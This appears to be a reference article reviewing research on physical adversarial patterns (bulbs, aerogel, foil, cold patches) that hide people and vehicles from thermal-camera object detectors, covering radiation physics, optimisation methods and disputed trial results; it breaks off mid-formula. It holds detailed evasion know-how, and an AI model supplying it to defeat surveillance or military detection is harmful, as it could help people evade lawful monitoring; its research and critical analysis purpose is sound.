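# Physical adversarial attacks on thermal infrared object detectors

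## What a thermal camera records and how software finds people and vehicles in it

A physical adversarial attack on a thermal infrared object detector is an arrangement of warm and cool areas, worn by a person or fixed to a vehicle, that makes image-recognition software, called a detector, miss the target in a thermal image. The target's shape is still visible in shades of grey, but the detector draws no box around it. Zhu, Li and colleagues reported the first such attack, which used a hand-held board of light bulbs, in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021). Since then, research groups have tried heaters, cooling elements, insulation hidden inside coats and metal film on cars.

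Thermal cameras work in total darkness, which makes them useful for night driving, security and armies. The military use explains much of the interest in these patterns, since a coat that defeats a pedestrian detector in a car park might also defeat a drone that searches for people at night. This is uncertain because the trials tested the patterns on research detectors, mostly at distances of a few metres. Whether the results carry over depends on how a thermal image forms and on what the researchers counted as a success.

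### Radiation that needs no lamp

Everything warmer than absolute zero gives off infrared radiation, and a hotter surface gives off more. *Interference Factors and Compensation Methods when Using Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement* (Pan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the laws involved. Planck's law gives the amount of radiation at each wavelength. Wien's law gives the wavelength at which a perfect emitter radiates most strongly, which in micrometres is 2,898 divided by the temperature in kelvins. This peak is at about 9.3 micrometres for a surface at 40°C (313 kelvins) and about 4 micrometres for one at 450°C.

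Thermal cameras work in two bands, long-wave infrared at about 8 to 14 micrometres and mid-wave infrared at about 3 to 5. Air is fairly transparent in both, although carbon dioxide absorbs strongly at 4.3 micrometres, inside the mid-wave band. People and parked cars radiate most strongly in the long-wave band, and the research concentrates there. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an electrically switchable patch built to hide people from detectors and lists the lack of a mid-wave version among its limitations.

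An attacker can target a detector that uses an ordinary camera by printing a pattern on paper or cloth, but a print has almost no effect in the thermal bands. Ink changes which colours of visible light a surface reflects, whereas a thermal image depends on how warm the surface is and how readily it radiates. The black and white parts of a printed sheet differ little in either respect, although strong sun warms the black parts more and produces a faint, uncontrolled pattern. Colour is generally a poor guide to thermal appearance. *MEC-Patch* (2026) lists the thermal properties of 26 industrial materials and gives the example of dark-coated aluminium and ceramic, which look alike but have opposite infrared signatures.

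Some infrared attacks target near-infrared cameras, which record reflected light rather than heat. Near-infrared light lies just beyond visible red, and objects at everyday temperatures emit almost none of it, so the scene needs a light source. Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, attacked security cameras that light the scene with LEDs at 0.85 micrometres. They put two kinds of tape on clothing. Retro-reflective tape sends the LED light straight back and appears white, while black insulating tape, the kind used on electrical wiring, reflects little and appears black.

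In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) shone an infrared flashlight through a transparent film onto traffic signs to mislead car cameras that lack an infrared filter. The pattern can be printed on the film because the ink only has to block the flashlight's light. Neither study is evidence about thermal cameras. The projected pattern disappears when the flashlight is switched off, whereas a thermal pattern needs no light.

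### The radiation balance

Real surfaces radiate less than the maximum possible at their temperature. The fraction they do radiate is the emissivity, ε, a number from 0 to 1. An opaque surface reflects whatever it does not absorb, and by Kirchhoff's law it absorbs the same fraction as it emits, so the reflected fraction is 1 − ε. Bare metal has a low emissivity and acts as a mirror for the heat radiation around it. Leaving out a geometrical factor for the lens and the pixel, Sova and Kolaříková (2025), in *Thermography Equation*, write the radiation that leaves each square metre of surface as

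W = ε σ T⁴ + (1 − ε) σ Tₛ⁴

where T is the temperature of the surface, Tₛ the temperature of its surroundings (both in kelvins) and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The camera receives the sum and has no direct way to separate the two parts. It reports the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the same total, and this is the apparent temperature. Narayanan, Ramanagopal and Narasimhan (2025), in *Dual Band Thermal Videography*, point out that near ordinary outdoor and indoor temperatures the emitted and reflected parts are of similar size, so the apparent temperature can be well off the true one.

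Car paint and aluminium film at the same temperature can appear about 14 degrees apart in a thermal image because their emissivities differ. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an emissivity of about 0.8 for a car's surface and about 0.1 for aluminium. A perfect emitter would give off 545.3 watts per square metre at 40°C and 418.8 at 20°C. If a car panel is at 40°C and everything around it is at 20°C, the bare paint emits and reflects a total of 0.8 × 545.3 + 0.2 × 418.8, or 520 watts per square metre, and appears to be at about 36°C. With aluminium film over the paint, the total is 0.1 × 545.3 + 0.9 × 418.8, or about 431 watts per square metre, and the panel appears to be at about 22°C.

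This calculation is approximate because σT⁴ counts radiation at every wavelength, while a camera responds only to its own band, and because it assumes one emissivity for all wavelengths. The first simplification makes little difference at these temperatures. Planck's law at 10 micrometres alone gives 36.3°C and 22.2°C, the same as the full sum to a tenth of a degree, and at 4 micrometres it gives 36.9°C and 22.7°C. The second simplification is less reliable. Narayanan and colleagues base their whole method on the fact that a material's emissivity can vary even within the long-wave band, so a value measured in one band can't safely be used in the other.

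For small temperature differences, the camera's signal rises almost linearly with temperature, and the balance simplifies to apparent temperature ≈ ε × surface temperature + (1 − ε) × surroundings' temperature. In the example, this again gives 36°C and 22°C. The contrast between two materials on the same warm surface is therefore roughly the difference in their emissivities times the difference between the surface and its surroundings, here 0.7 × 20 = 14 degrees. If the panel cools to the temperature of its surroundings, the contrast disappears, no matter how shiny the film is. Chen and colleagues measured a contrast of 2 to 3 degrees between the low- and high-emissivity cells of their patch, and reported that the device can shift its emissivity by up to 0.32. By the rule above, that contrast is consistent with a surface six to nine degrees warmer than its surroundings.

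### What an attacker can change

An attacker can change the surface temperature and the emissivity but has little control over the third quantity in the balance, the temperature of the surroundings.

Bulbs and heaters raise the surface temperature in chosen places. Cooling elements lower it, as does insulation, which keeps body heat from reaching the outer fabric. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed pieces of aerogel, a very light insulator, inside a coat, and the fabric over them appeared as dark squares. When the air is above about 30°C, the squares come close to body temperature and the pattern fades.

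Changing a surface's emissivity changes its apparent temperature but not its true temperature, which can avoid a lot of heating or cooling. To make the bare car panel look as cool as the aluminium film, an attacker would have to cool it from 40°C to about 23°C and keep it there despite the heat of the engine.

The two approaches also differ in how sharp a pattern they can make. Heat flows sideways through any material that carries it, so a warm spot has no edge. When Zhu, Li and colleagues measured the temperature across a single lit bulb, the readings fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve closely:

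g(r) = s · exp(−r² / 2w²)

Here r is the distance from the centre, s the height of the peak and w the width. The extra warmth is 61% of its peak at a distance w from the centre and 14% at 2w. Neighbouring spots run into each other, so a design with crisp squares or thin lines comes out as soft blobs. The team therefore designed with blobs from the start. An emissivity pattern avoids this blurring because film and paint can sit side by side at the same temperature, with a boundary as sharp as the cut. However, Chen and colleagues note that passive materials of this kind offer only two or three fixed levels, while a heater can in principle produce any shade in between.

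### From radiation to grey levels

A thermal camera has a lens, a heat-sensitive detector chip, signal electronics and a display or data output. In the common uncooled type, the chip is a microbolometer, a grid of tiny elements. *District-scale surface temperatures generated from high-resolution longitudinal thermal infrared images* (2023) describes how long-wave radiation changes the elements' electrical resistance, which the camera converts to apparent temperature. Each element yields one pixel with a single value, so the image has no colour. Fabric, skin and paint also show far less texture than in a photograph.

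To account for the air between the object and the camera, Sova and Kolaříková multiply the whole balance by τ, the fraction of radiation that gets through, and add (1 − τ) times the air's own emission. Neighbouring patches are seen through the same air, so subtracting one from the other cancels the air's emission and leaves their contrast multiplied by τ. If 70% of the radiation gets through, the 14-degree contrast on the car shrinks to about 10. This loss is small enough to ignore in a laboratory, but may not be over a kilometre.

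SPIE's *Beyond resolution, sensitivity looms large for infrared thermal imaging cameras* describes thermal sensitivity (NETD) as the smallest temperature difference that a camera can detect. More exactly, it is the difference that produces a signal equal to the camera's random noise. The camera in the bulb-board trial had an NETD under 0.06 degrees. A contrast of 2 degrees is more than thirty times that, so sensor noise hardly disturbs a pattern at close range.

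Contrast adjustment disturbs it more. *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) explains that the chip delivers 11- or 14-bit readings (14 bits allow 16,384 levels) but an ordinary scene fills only a narrow part of this range, so cameras for human viewers stretch the useful part and output 8 bits, or 256 levels. The simplest version of this automatic gain control, described in FTMC's *Noise Equivalent Temperature Difference (NETD)*, finds the hottest and coldest points in the frame and spreads the shades between them.

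If temperatures in the scene range from 10°C to 40°C, the car's bare paint and the film are about 120 grey levels apart. When a running engine part at 90°C comes into view, the gap shrinks to 45 levels, although nothing on the car has changed. Real cameras use more elaborate methods than a linear stretch, but the gap still depends on the rest of the frame.

The conversion method affects software as well as human viewers. *Thermal Chameleon* (2024) compares detector performance across several ways of reducing 14-bit images to 8 bits, and *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (Liiv, Soodla and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the choice materially affected detection. The *Survey* adds that systems built for automatic detection and tracking tend to use the raw readings, because the 8-bit conversion permanently discards information. A pattern that works on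 contrast-stretched images has therefore not yet been tested on the input that a purpose-built tracker would use.

### Boxes, scores and thresholds

A detector is a neural network trained on thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects it should find. Its input is grey levels, with no separate information about temperature or emissivity. Liiv and colleagues sort current designs into three families. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO series, predict all boxes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then classify them. Transformer detectors, such as DETR, relate all parts of the image to one another.

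A detector's training images limit what it can recognise. The bulb board, the car stickers, the aerogel coat and Chen's patch all relied on one collection from the camera maker FLIR. It holds 10,228 thermal images of streets and highways in Santa Barbara, California, taken between November and May, many of them frames from the same short videos. A detector trained on these images has learned to find pedestrians and cars at street level in a mild climate, but not people seen from a drone. The collection comes in two forms, 16-bit originals and contrast-adjusted 8-bit copies, and *Joint tone mapping and denoising of thermal infrared images* (2023) had to evaluate the copies without knowing how FLIR made them.

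For each candidate object, the detector outputs an object score, a class score and a box that gives the object's position and size. The object score, from 0 to 1, rates the evidence that the box contains any object, and the class score rates the evidence for a label such as "person" or "car". Most attackers compute a pattern designed to lower the object score.

A predicted box counts as a detection only if its score passes a chosen threshold. Researchers also require the box to be in the right place, which usually means that the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target images in which no box meets both requirements.

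The threshold strongly affects the attack success rate (ASR). For example, in ten hypothetical images of a person wearing a pattern, the best-placed box might have object scores of 0.05, 0.12, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.41, 0.52, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.81. In ten matching images of the same person in ordinary clothes, the scores might be 0.55, 0.68, 0.74, 0.79, 0.83, 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95.

| Threshold | Missed in ordinary clothes | Missed with the pattern (ASR) |
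|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 90% |

The pattern and the detector are the same in every row. Published thresholds vary about this much, from 0.7 for the aerogel coat and 0.6 for the car stickers to 0.3 for Chen's patch, which is the hardest test for the attacker. Zhu, Huang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that their coat's ASR rose with it and stayed well above that of ordinary clothing and randomly placed squares throughout. They defend 0.7 as a normal setting because a higher threshold misses ordinary pedestrians and a lower one produces false alarms. That is a fair choice for a car that must not brake for false alarms. An operator who would rather check ten false alarms than miss one person would set the threshold lower, and would miss fewer people in patterned coats than an ASR measured at 0.7 suggests.

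The middle column of the table matters too, because detectors miss some people even without an attack. An ASR means little without the miss rates for the bare target and for a control pattern, such as a blank board or randomly placed patches. The control shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the body with anything at all. The ASR is also measured per image, whereas a camera that watches someone for several seconds has many chances to detect them. At an ASR of 80%, a person would escape notice in ten successive frames only about one time in nine if the frames were independent. Successive frames are similar, so the person's true odds of escaping notice are better, but the ASR alone is not enough to calculate by how much.

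Some studies, including the one with bulbs, report average precision (AP) instead. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the threshold changes, so it depends on whether real objects score higher than false alarms rather than on any single threshold.

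The two measures can therefore give very different results for the same pattern. Suppose that in each set of ten images the detector also draws three false boxes, with scores of 0.61, 0.45 and 0.30. Averaging the precision at each correct detection gives an AP of about 0.99 for ordinary clothes and about 0.80 for the pattern. The pattern lowers AP by about 20 points, but at a threshold of 0.6 it raises the share of missed images from 10% to 80%. Without the false boxes, the AP would not drop at all. Neither measure can be converted into the other, so a ranking of attacks that mixes them is not meaningful.

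### What the attacker knows

To compute a pattern, an attacker needs some information about the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network, including its structure and weights, and can calculate directly how each change to the pattern would affect the object score. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the structure or weights. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and treats transferability as a separate topic.

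The term "black-box" covers two different situations. Zimmer and colleagues assume that the attacker can feed images to the system and read its scores as often as necessary. Niu and colleagues also found their tape patterns through repeated queries. Someone who wants to hide from a hostile drone has no such access and can only design a pattern on another detector, without knowing whether it will work on the drone's. A pattern's success against detectors other than the one it was designed on is called transfer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested transfer by designing car stickers with full ("white-box") access to Faster R-CNN, then running them unchanged against six other detectors. For anyone facing an unknown military system, transfer results matter most, and a white-box result is at best an upper limit on how well a pattern will work.

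## Computer simulations of heat patterns that defeat a detector

Research teams usually design a pattern on a computer before making it. A program takes thermal images of people, darkens or brightens some pixels to imitate cold or warm material, runs the detector on the altered images and adjusts the pattern to lower the object score. Simulation is inexpensive, so researchers have tried far more designs and detectors this way than on volunteers. The meaning of the resulting scores depends on the quantity the program minimises and on how closely the altered pixels resemble real material.

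### The quantity to minimise

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, give the objective in its fullest form. In slightly simplified notation it is

L(θ) = (1 / NK) Σᵢ Σₖ s( tₖ( A(xᵢ, θ) ) )

The list of numbers θ describes the pattern. A(xᵢ, θ) is the i-th of N images with the pattern drawn on the person, tₖ is one of K random changes to that image, and s is the object score the detector then gives the person. The program searches for the θ that minimizes the average score L.

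The random changes imitate how the pattern shifts, tilts, and varies in apparent size and brightness when someone wears it. Researchers call averaging over these changes "expectation over transformation". Suppose pattern A scores 0.05 on the original image but 0.60, 0.55 and 0.70 on three shifted copies, while pattern B scores 0.25 on the original and 0.30, 0.20 and 0.29 on the copies. A is better on the original image, but B is the better choice for a coat that moves because its average is lower, at 0.26 against 0.475.

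The averaging protects only against the changes the designer includes. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, shifted their pattern by up to 10 pixels, turned it by up to 5 degrees and scaled it to between 0.9 and 1.1 times its original size. A person who turns sideways is far outside those ranges. Some teams also bend the pattern with a thin plate spline, a smooth distortion that imitates folds in cloth.

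A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one person before it discards the duplicates, so the score s also needs a definition. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, minimised the highest score among the boxes. Yong and colleagues summed −ln(1 − s) over every box on the person. The highest-scoring boxes contribute most to this sum (2.30 for a score of 0.9, but 0.11 for a score of 0.1). Because the sum includes every box, a second box is less likely to detect the person when the first one fails.

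Most of the studies in this section set N to 1 and compute a new pattern for every image instead of averaging over people. This makes the task much easier because each pattern has to work on only one person, in one pose, against one background.

### How physics shrinks the search

A person 120 pixels tall and 50 wide covers up to 6,000 pixels. A purely digital attack can set each pixel to any of 256 grey levels, and with white-box access it can calculate whether to brighten or darken each one, producing a pattern that no garment could reproduce.

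Wei and colleagues measured how much the attack success rate (ASR) falls when the pattern must be buildable. They used a single material, aerogel, so the grey level was fixed and the program selected only which pixels to cover. With no other restriction, the ASR in simulation was 100%, but the covered pixels were scattered over the body like a QR code. A penalty on half-covered pixels lowered the ASR to 99.6%. Adding a term that favours covered pixels with covered neighbours produced a patch that someone could cut out, but lowered the ASR to 93.6%. Both the shape and the position of the patch mattered. Five ordinary shapes, such as squares and triangles, averaged 54% at the computed position, and the computed shape averaged 60% at five random positions.

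Heat sources allow even less freedom. The bulb board's design consists of blurred spots of known height and width, so only each spot's horizontal and vertical position can vary.

For an earlier aerogel garment, Zhu and colleagues used a grid of cells, each either covered or bare. Such a grid is awkward to improve in small steps because a cell has no half-covered state. A technique called Gumbel-softmax solves this by giving each cell a probability p of being dark and drawing a soft version of the cell at random:

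d = 1 / (1 + exp(−[ln(p / (1 − p)) + g₁ − g₂] / τ))

Here d is the cell's darkness, from 0 to 1. The noise terms g₁ and g₂ each equal −ln(−ln u) for a random u between 0 and 1. The setting τ, called the temperature although it is unrelated to heat, controls how close d comes to 0 or 1.

For a cell with p = 0.6 and random draws of 0.3 and 0.7, g₁ is −0.19, g₂ is 1.03 and the square bracket comes to −0.81. At τ = 1 the darkness is 0.31. If p rises to 0.61 and the draws stay the same, the darkness rises to 0.32, so the program can calculate how a small change in p would affect the detector's score. At τ = 0.1 the original cell has a darkness of 0.0003, which is effectively bare. Over many draws the cell would come out dark 60% of the time. As the search goes on, most probabilities drift towards 0 or 1, and the designer covers the cells that end up near 1.

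The team's later coat has a pattern of identical squares instead of a grid. The program sets where each square goes on a 3D model of a body, using about two numbers per square. The 3D model handles some changes that flat image editing can't, because the program can view it from any side, and squares near the edge of the torso look narrower, as they would on a real person.

### Searching with scores alone

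Calculating any of these small improvements requires white-box access. An attacker who can only submit images and read the scores can use evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate patterns, tests them all, and builds new candidates from the better ones. This works only if a few numbers can describe a pattern, which the physical limits on heat patterns ensure.

In *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023) present AdvIB, a method that searches for the best positions and angles of small hot and cold blocks. It uses differential evolution, which takes one candidate arrangement and adds a fraction of the difference between two others. If one block's horizontal position is 0.40 in the first candidate and 0.70 and 0.50 in the other two, and the fraction is 0.5, the new position is 0.40 + 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.50. The program then mixes the new numbers with the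 old ones at random and keeps the new candidate only if the detector gives it a lower score. The steps shrink as the candidates become more alike.

With seven blocks, AdvIB hid 49.2% of the people from YOLOv3, a common one-stage detector, while randomly placed blocks of the same number and size hid 44.6%. With ten larger blocks, AdvIB hid 76.8% and random placement hid 74.2%. Nearly all of the effect came from covering people with hot and cold rectangles rather than from working out where to put them.

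In *Adversarial Infrared Curves* (2023), Hu and Shi replaced the blocks with two dark curves (AdvIC). Each is a quadratic Bézier curve, which three points define, so the whole pattern takes twelve numbers. They used particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate moves through the space of possible patterns with a velocity:

new velocity = 0.9 × old velocity + 0.8 × (own best − position) + 0.7 × (swarm's best − position)

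Suppose a point on a curve is at pixel 30 and moving at 2 pixels per step. The candidate's own best result so far had the point at 34, and the swarm's best had it at 40. The new velocity is 1.8 + 3.2 + 7.0 = 12, so the point moves to pixel 42. It overshoots both best positions, which is how the swarm explores the area around them.

The two curves hid 94.8% of people from YOLOv3 after an average of 68 queries. The paper describes the curve as the most effective shape, but in its own results a plain circle did better, hiding 97.2% in 21 queries. In *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (AdvIG), Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested more simple shapes. Two lines succeeded 93.1% of the time and a triangle 86.8%, while a single dark ellipse succeeded 100% of the time after an average of 2.6 queries. That is too few for a swarm search to improve on its first random guesses, so those guesses must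 have been enough. Large dark ovals on a torso evidently defeat this detector almost wherever they are placed. The result is specific to people. Against vehicles, the ellipse's success rate averaged 50.4% across six detectors and the triangle's 82.2%.

Careful search mattered more for AdvGrid, an eight-by-eight grid of cold and bare cells with 2⁶⁴ possible patterns. *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi, 2024) uses a genetic algorithm, which swaps runs of cells between pairs of candidates and occasionally flips a cell. This method suits on/off choices, and it reached an ASR of 80.0%. On the same grid, differential evolution reached 74.7%, particle swarm 62.5%, and random search, which keeps the best of many guesses, 58.6%. The choice of search method therefore changed the ASR by up to 21 points, although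 random search still reached most of the best score.

### Fourier shapes and one pattern for everyone

Two papers from 2026 address weaknesses of the earlier work. Yong and colleagues worked on the choice between free pixels, which need penalties to hold them together, and smooth outlines, which earlier teams could optimise only by slow black-box search. They describe the edge of a patch as a Fourier series:

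F(t) = Σ cₖ e^(ikt), with k from −6 to 6 and t from 0 to 2π

As t runs from 0 to 2π, F(t) traces a closed loop. The term c₀ fixes its centre, c₁ and c₋₁ make it an ellipse, and the higher terms add dents and bulges. Thirteen complex numbers describe the outline. To turn the loop into pixels, the program computes a winding number for each pixel, which is the number of times the loop goes round it. For a simple loop, this number is 1 inside and 0 outside. The winding number changes smoothly with the coefficients, so the program can calculate how each coefficient affects the detector's score.

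The test images came from LLVIP, a collection of paired visible and infrared images made for low-light research. The team picked about 120 pedestrians that the detector had scored highest and computed a patch shape for each. On average, the patch covered 11.7% of the person's bounding box and lowered the score by 0.72, compared with 0.32 when the series stopped at k = 3.

The team plotted the attack success rate (ASR) at every confidence threshold for its own Fourier shapes and for three earlier methods that it reran. One of the earlier methods, a smooth-outlined patch meant for both visible and infrared cameras, had an ASR of about 95% at a threshold of 0.8 but 10% at 0.6, because it had lowered most confidence scores only slightly, to between those two values. The Fourier shapes had a higher ASR than all three earlier methods at every threshold, and their ASR stayed high even at low thresholds.

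They lost much of this advantage outdoors. A person holding a patch cut from foil-faced insulation walked towards the camera from 45 metres away to 15. At a threshold of 0.5, the patch hid the person in 100% of images at 35 to 45 metres, 88% at 25 to 35 and 31% at 15 to 25. At a threshold of 0.1, it hid the person in no more than 11% of images at any distance. The paper gives no miss rates for a person without a patch over the same distances, so some of the success at long range may be due to the person's small size in the image.

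The second paper, *Thermal Topology Collapse*, returns to averaging over people. Hu, Guo and colleagues used particle swarm optimization to find one pattern, a six-by-six grid of cold cells with curved edges, that works on a whole set of images. They call it the first universal physical attack on infrared detectors. That may be right for pedestrians, but Zhu and colleagues had already designed a single set of car stickers for many angles, distances and scenes.

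The team tested nine detectors on five sets of images. On the FLIR street images described earlier, the pattern hid 62.4% of people from YOLOv3, compared with 55.4% for random search using the same kind of cells. Results for the other detectors varied widely. Faster R-CNN missed 89.9% of people and the transformer detector DETR missed 20.2%. The team had computed a new pattern for each of these two detectors, so "universal" means that one pattern is used for many people, not for many detectors.

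The team also re-optimised three rival methods, including AdvIC and AdvGrid, as shared patterns. Against YOLOv3, the new pattern averaged 55.4% over the five sets, compared with 45.4% for the best rival. The team then reused the pattern from the FLIR images, unchanged, on the other four sets. It reports an average of 51.8%, but that figure includes the FLIR images. The average for the other four sets is 49.1%, with results ranging from 77.0% on MFNet, which has cluttered backgrounds, to 34.3% on M3FD, which covers varied weather.

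### Why published scores disagree

In a vehicle trial by Wei and colleagues, their aerogel patch succeeded in 696 of 750 video frames, or 92.8%. When other researchers reran the method, it scored 14.97% on a 3D car model and 23.66% in a later comparison on pedestrians. This gap has at least three likely causes, and other results indicate how large the effect of each can be.

Wei and colleagues compute the patch for a particular image, but a 3D model lets a tester view the car from every side, so the patch has to work from many angles. AdvIC was much less effective when images shared a pattern. It hid 94.8% of people from YOLOv3 when each image had its own curves. A single shared AdvIC pattern, tested on the same FLIR selection with the same detector and threshold, hid less than the 62.4% hidden by the new universal pattern, a drop of more than 32 points from the per-image result.

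Changing the detector can matter even more. Wei and colleagues used Rotated Cascade R-CNN, a detector for aerial images, for vehicles and YOLOv3 for pedestrians. AdvGrid's simulated attack success rate ranged from 87.2% on Faster R-CNN to 6.1% on DETR, even though the search was run again for each detector.

The fall from 95% to 10% in the rerun by Yong and colleagues shows that thresholds have a similar effect. Yong and colleagues also found the aerogel patch highly sensitive to the threshold. Wei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 in most of their pedestrian trials and 0.7 when they compared the patch with aerogel clothing.

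The gap between 92.8% and 14.97% means that 92.8% can't be used as a general measure of how well the patch works. It does not prove that the original trial was wrong or the rerun unfair, because either a different detector or a different threshold could explain a gap that wide.

AP can be just as misleading. Wei and colleagues report that their aerogel patch cut YOLOv3's AP from 100% to 12.05% in simulation. When Yong and colleagues reran the patch, also on YOLOv3, AP stayed above 91%. The lowest AP for any method they tested was 91.04%, for the Fourier shapes. The images differed, but Yong and colleagues point to another cause, which is that earlier papers often ignored all boxes that scored below 0.5. Suppose a pattern pushes the scores for eight out of ten people below 0.5 and there are no false alarms. AP is then 20% if only boxes above 0.5 count, because recall stops at 20%, but 100%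 if all boxes count, because the detector still finds everyone.

The same attack can score differently even in papers that share authors, images and detectors. AdvIB averages 49.9% over six detectors in its own paper, 56.7% in the AdvIC paper and 52.3% in the AdvGrid paper, and Hu is an author of all three. HotCold Block, an older attack that uses hot and cold patches in a three-by-three layout, has a physical ASR of 64.8% in the AdvGrid paper and 51.6% in the AdvIG paper.

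Independent replications with real materials would be more conclusive, but they are rare. Wei and colleagues left the bulb board out of their physical comparison because it was hard to rebuild, and used the original paper's data for aerogel clothing. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) omits two rival methods from its physical tests because special materials, such as low-emissivity film, were unavailable.

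### What a simulation leaves out

Cold and hot patches tested against YOLOv3 do not rank in the same order on people as they do in simulation, which suggests that simulation is not a good guide to how well a design works in reality.

| Design | ASR in simulation | ASR on real people | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvIB, seven blocks | 49.2% | 93.0% (front view) | 3.8–8.6 m |
| AdvIC, two curves | 94.8% | 67.2% | 4.8–8.4 m |
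| AdvIG, two lines | 93.1% | 61.1% | 2–6 m |
| AdvIG, one ellipse | 100% | 96.2% | 2–6 m |
| AdvGrid | 80.0% | 91.9% | 6–11 m |
| Universal pattern (2026) | 62.4% | 92.6% | 4.8–8.4 m |

Three of the six designs did better in physical tests than in simulation, AdvIB by 44 points, but real people are not easier to hide in general. Hu and Shi suggest a reason in their discussion of transfer tests. The street images contain many different people and complicated backgrounds, while the people in their own physical images look similar and stand in front of simple backgrounds. The physical tests therefore covered a narrower range of people and scenes, though the simulated tests did not include any physics.

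The simulations leave out heat flow, so a simulated patch has the same darkness from edge to edge and keeps it indefinitely. A real cold patch under a coat cools the fabric around it, loses contact when the wearer moves, and slowly warms up. The cold patches in the AdvIB trial stayed at 24°C for about four hours, and those in the AdvIC trial for ten.

The simulated material is also usually too cold. AdvGrid's 80.0% ASR is for cells painted pure black, the coldest shade in the image. When Tiliwalidi and colleagues repeated the simulation with lighter greys, the ASR fell to 47.2% at grey level 102 and 27.8% at level 153, where the cells look much like the person. In the earlier example of a scene from 10°C to 40°C, a patch at 24°C would appear at level 119, between those two. On a cold night, that patch is warmer than much of the background. Wei and colleagues avoided part of this problem by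 photographing their aerogel with an infrared camera and using the grey level they measured, but that level holds only for the conditions in which they took the picture.

The program also pastes its pattern into a finished image, after the camera has adjusted the contrast. A real patch is in the scene before this adjustment, so a very cold or hot one can also change the grey level of the person wearing it.

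Finally, the choice of test images limits these results. The tests of AdvIB, AdvIC, AdvIG and AdvGrid, and the FLIR tests of the universal pattern, included only people more than 120 pixels tall, which left 1,011 images, about a tenth of the FLIR collection. Hu and colleagues explain that very small targets make training and testing unstable. The filter also removes the distant people whom a surveillance camera or drone would most often need to find.

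## Trials with bulbs, heaters and cooling elements

The first patterns that researchers built and filmed used active elements, which heat or cool by themselves instead of only blocking or reflecting radiation. Some run on electricity, and others are chemical pastes like those in hand warmers and cooling pads.

### The bulb board

Zhu, Li and colleagues considered diodes and resistors for their 2021 attack but chose small bulbs, because a bulb's brightness is a good indication of its temperature. The bulb they measured appeared in a thermal image as a Gaussian spot that peaked 10.62 degrees above its surroundings.

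They computed the pattern on 710 street images and tested it on 301 others. Nine spots lowered the AP of YOLOv3 by 46.02%, 22 spots by 64.12% and 36 spots by 66.88%. They chose 22 because more bulbs added little. A pattern of free pixels, which nobody could build, lowered AP by 74.57%, so the restriction to bulbs made the drop about ten points smaller. The pattern's size had a larger effect than this restriction. The simulated pattern was a fifth as tall as the person, and doubling its sides raised the drop in AP to 95.42%.

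The team built its board on a 35 cm square of cardboard, a fifth of the height of someone 1.75 metres tall. The board ran on batteries, drew no more than 22 watts and cost under five dollars. Volunteers walked the same path three times, once with the lit board, once with a blank board and once with nothing. The team filmed them from 3 to 15 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side. It recorded 20 videos of 5 to 10 seconds each, half of them indoors, and took 1,853 frames for each condition. Average precision fell by 34.48% with the bulbs and by 14.91% with the blank board.

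### How much the arrangement explains

The blank board alone produced 43% of the full effect. It covers part of the torso with a surface close to air temperature, and carrying it changes the position of the arms. The bulbs account for the other 19.57 points, but their computed positions may not be the reason, since any scatter of warm spots might confuse a detector.

The 2021 paper had no filmed test of this. A longer journal version, *Hiding from thermal imaging pedestrian detectors in the physical world* (2024), adds a board with randomly placed bulbs, which lowered AP by 17.06%. The full drop of 34.48 points then splits into three parts:

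- 14.91 points (43%) from holding a board
- 2.15 points (6%) from having bulbs on it
- 17.42 points (51%) from the computed arrangement

The arrangement therefore accounts for about half of the effect, assuming the contributions are additive. The simulated results split almost the same way, with drops of 29.69% for a blank patch, 33.01% for random spots and 64.12% for the computed pattern. However, a single random layout is a weak control because it may be unusually good or bad. The journal version also repeats the 2021 figures for the other two boards, so the team may have filmed the random board on a different occasion.

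All three boards were about half as effective on film as in simulation, probably because the filmed people were easier to detect than those in the street images. If the real bulbs had reproduced the pattern badly, only the computed board should have lost much of its effect, but the blank board lost just as large a share.

### Why 1,853 frames are not 1,853 trials

The three conditions together have 5,559 frames, or about 185 seconds of footage at 30 frames per second. That fits a total of 20 videos of about nine seconds each, not 20 per condition, so each board probably appeared in only about seven walks. The paper mentions "several" actors but gives no number.

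Frames from the same walk are near-copies of one another. At a normal walking pace, a person moves less than 5 cm between frames, in front of the same background and in the same clothes. A detector that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations such a sample is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

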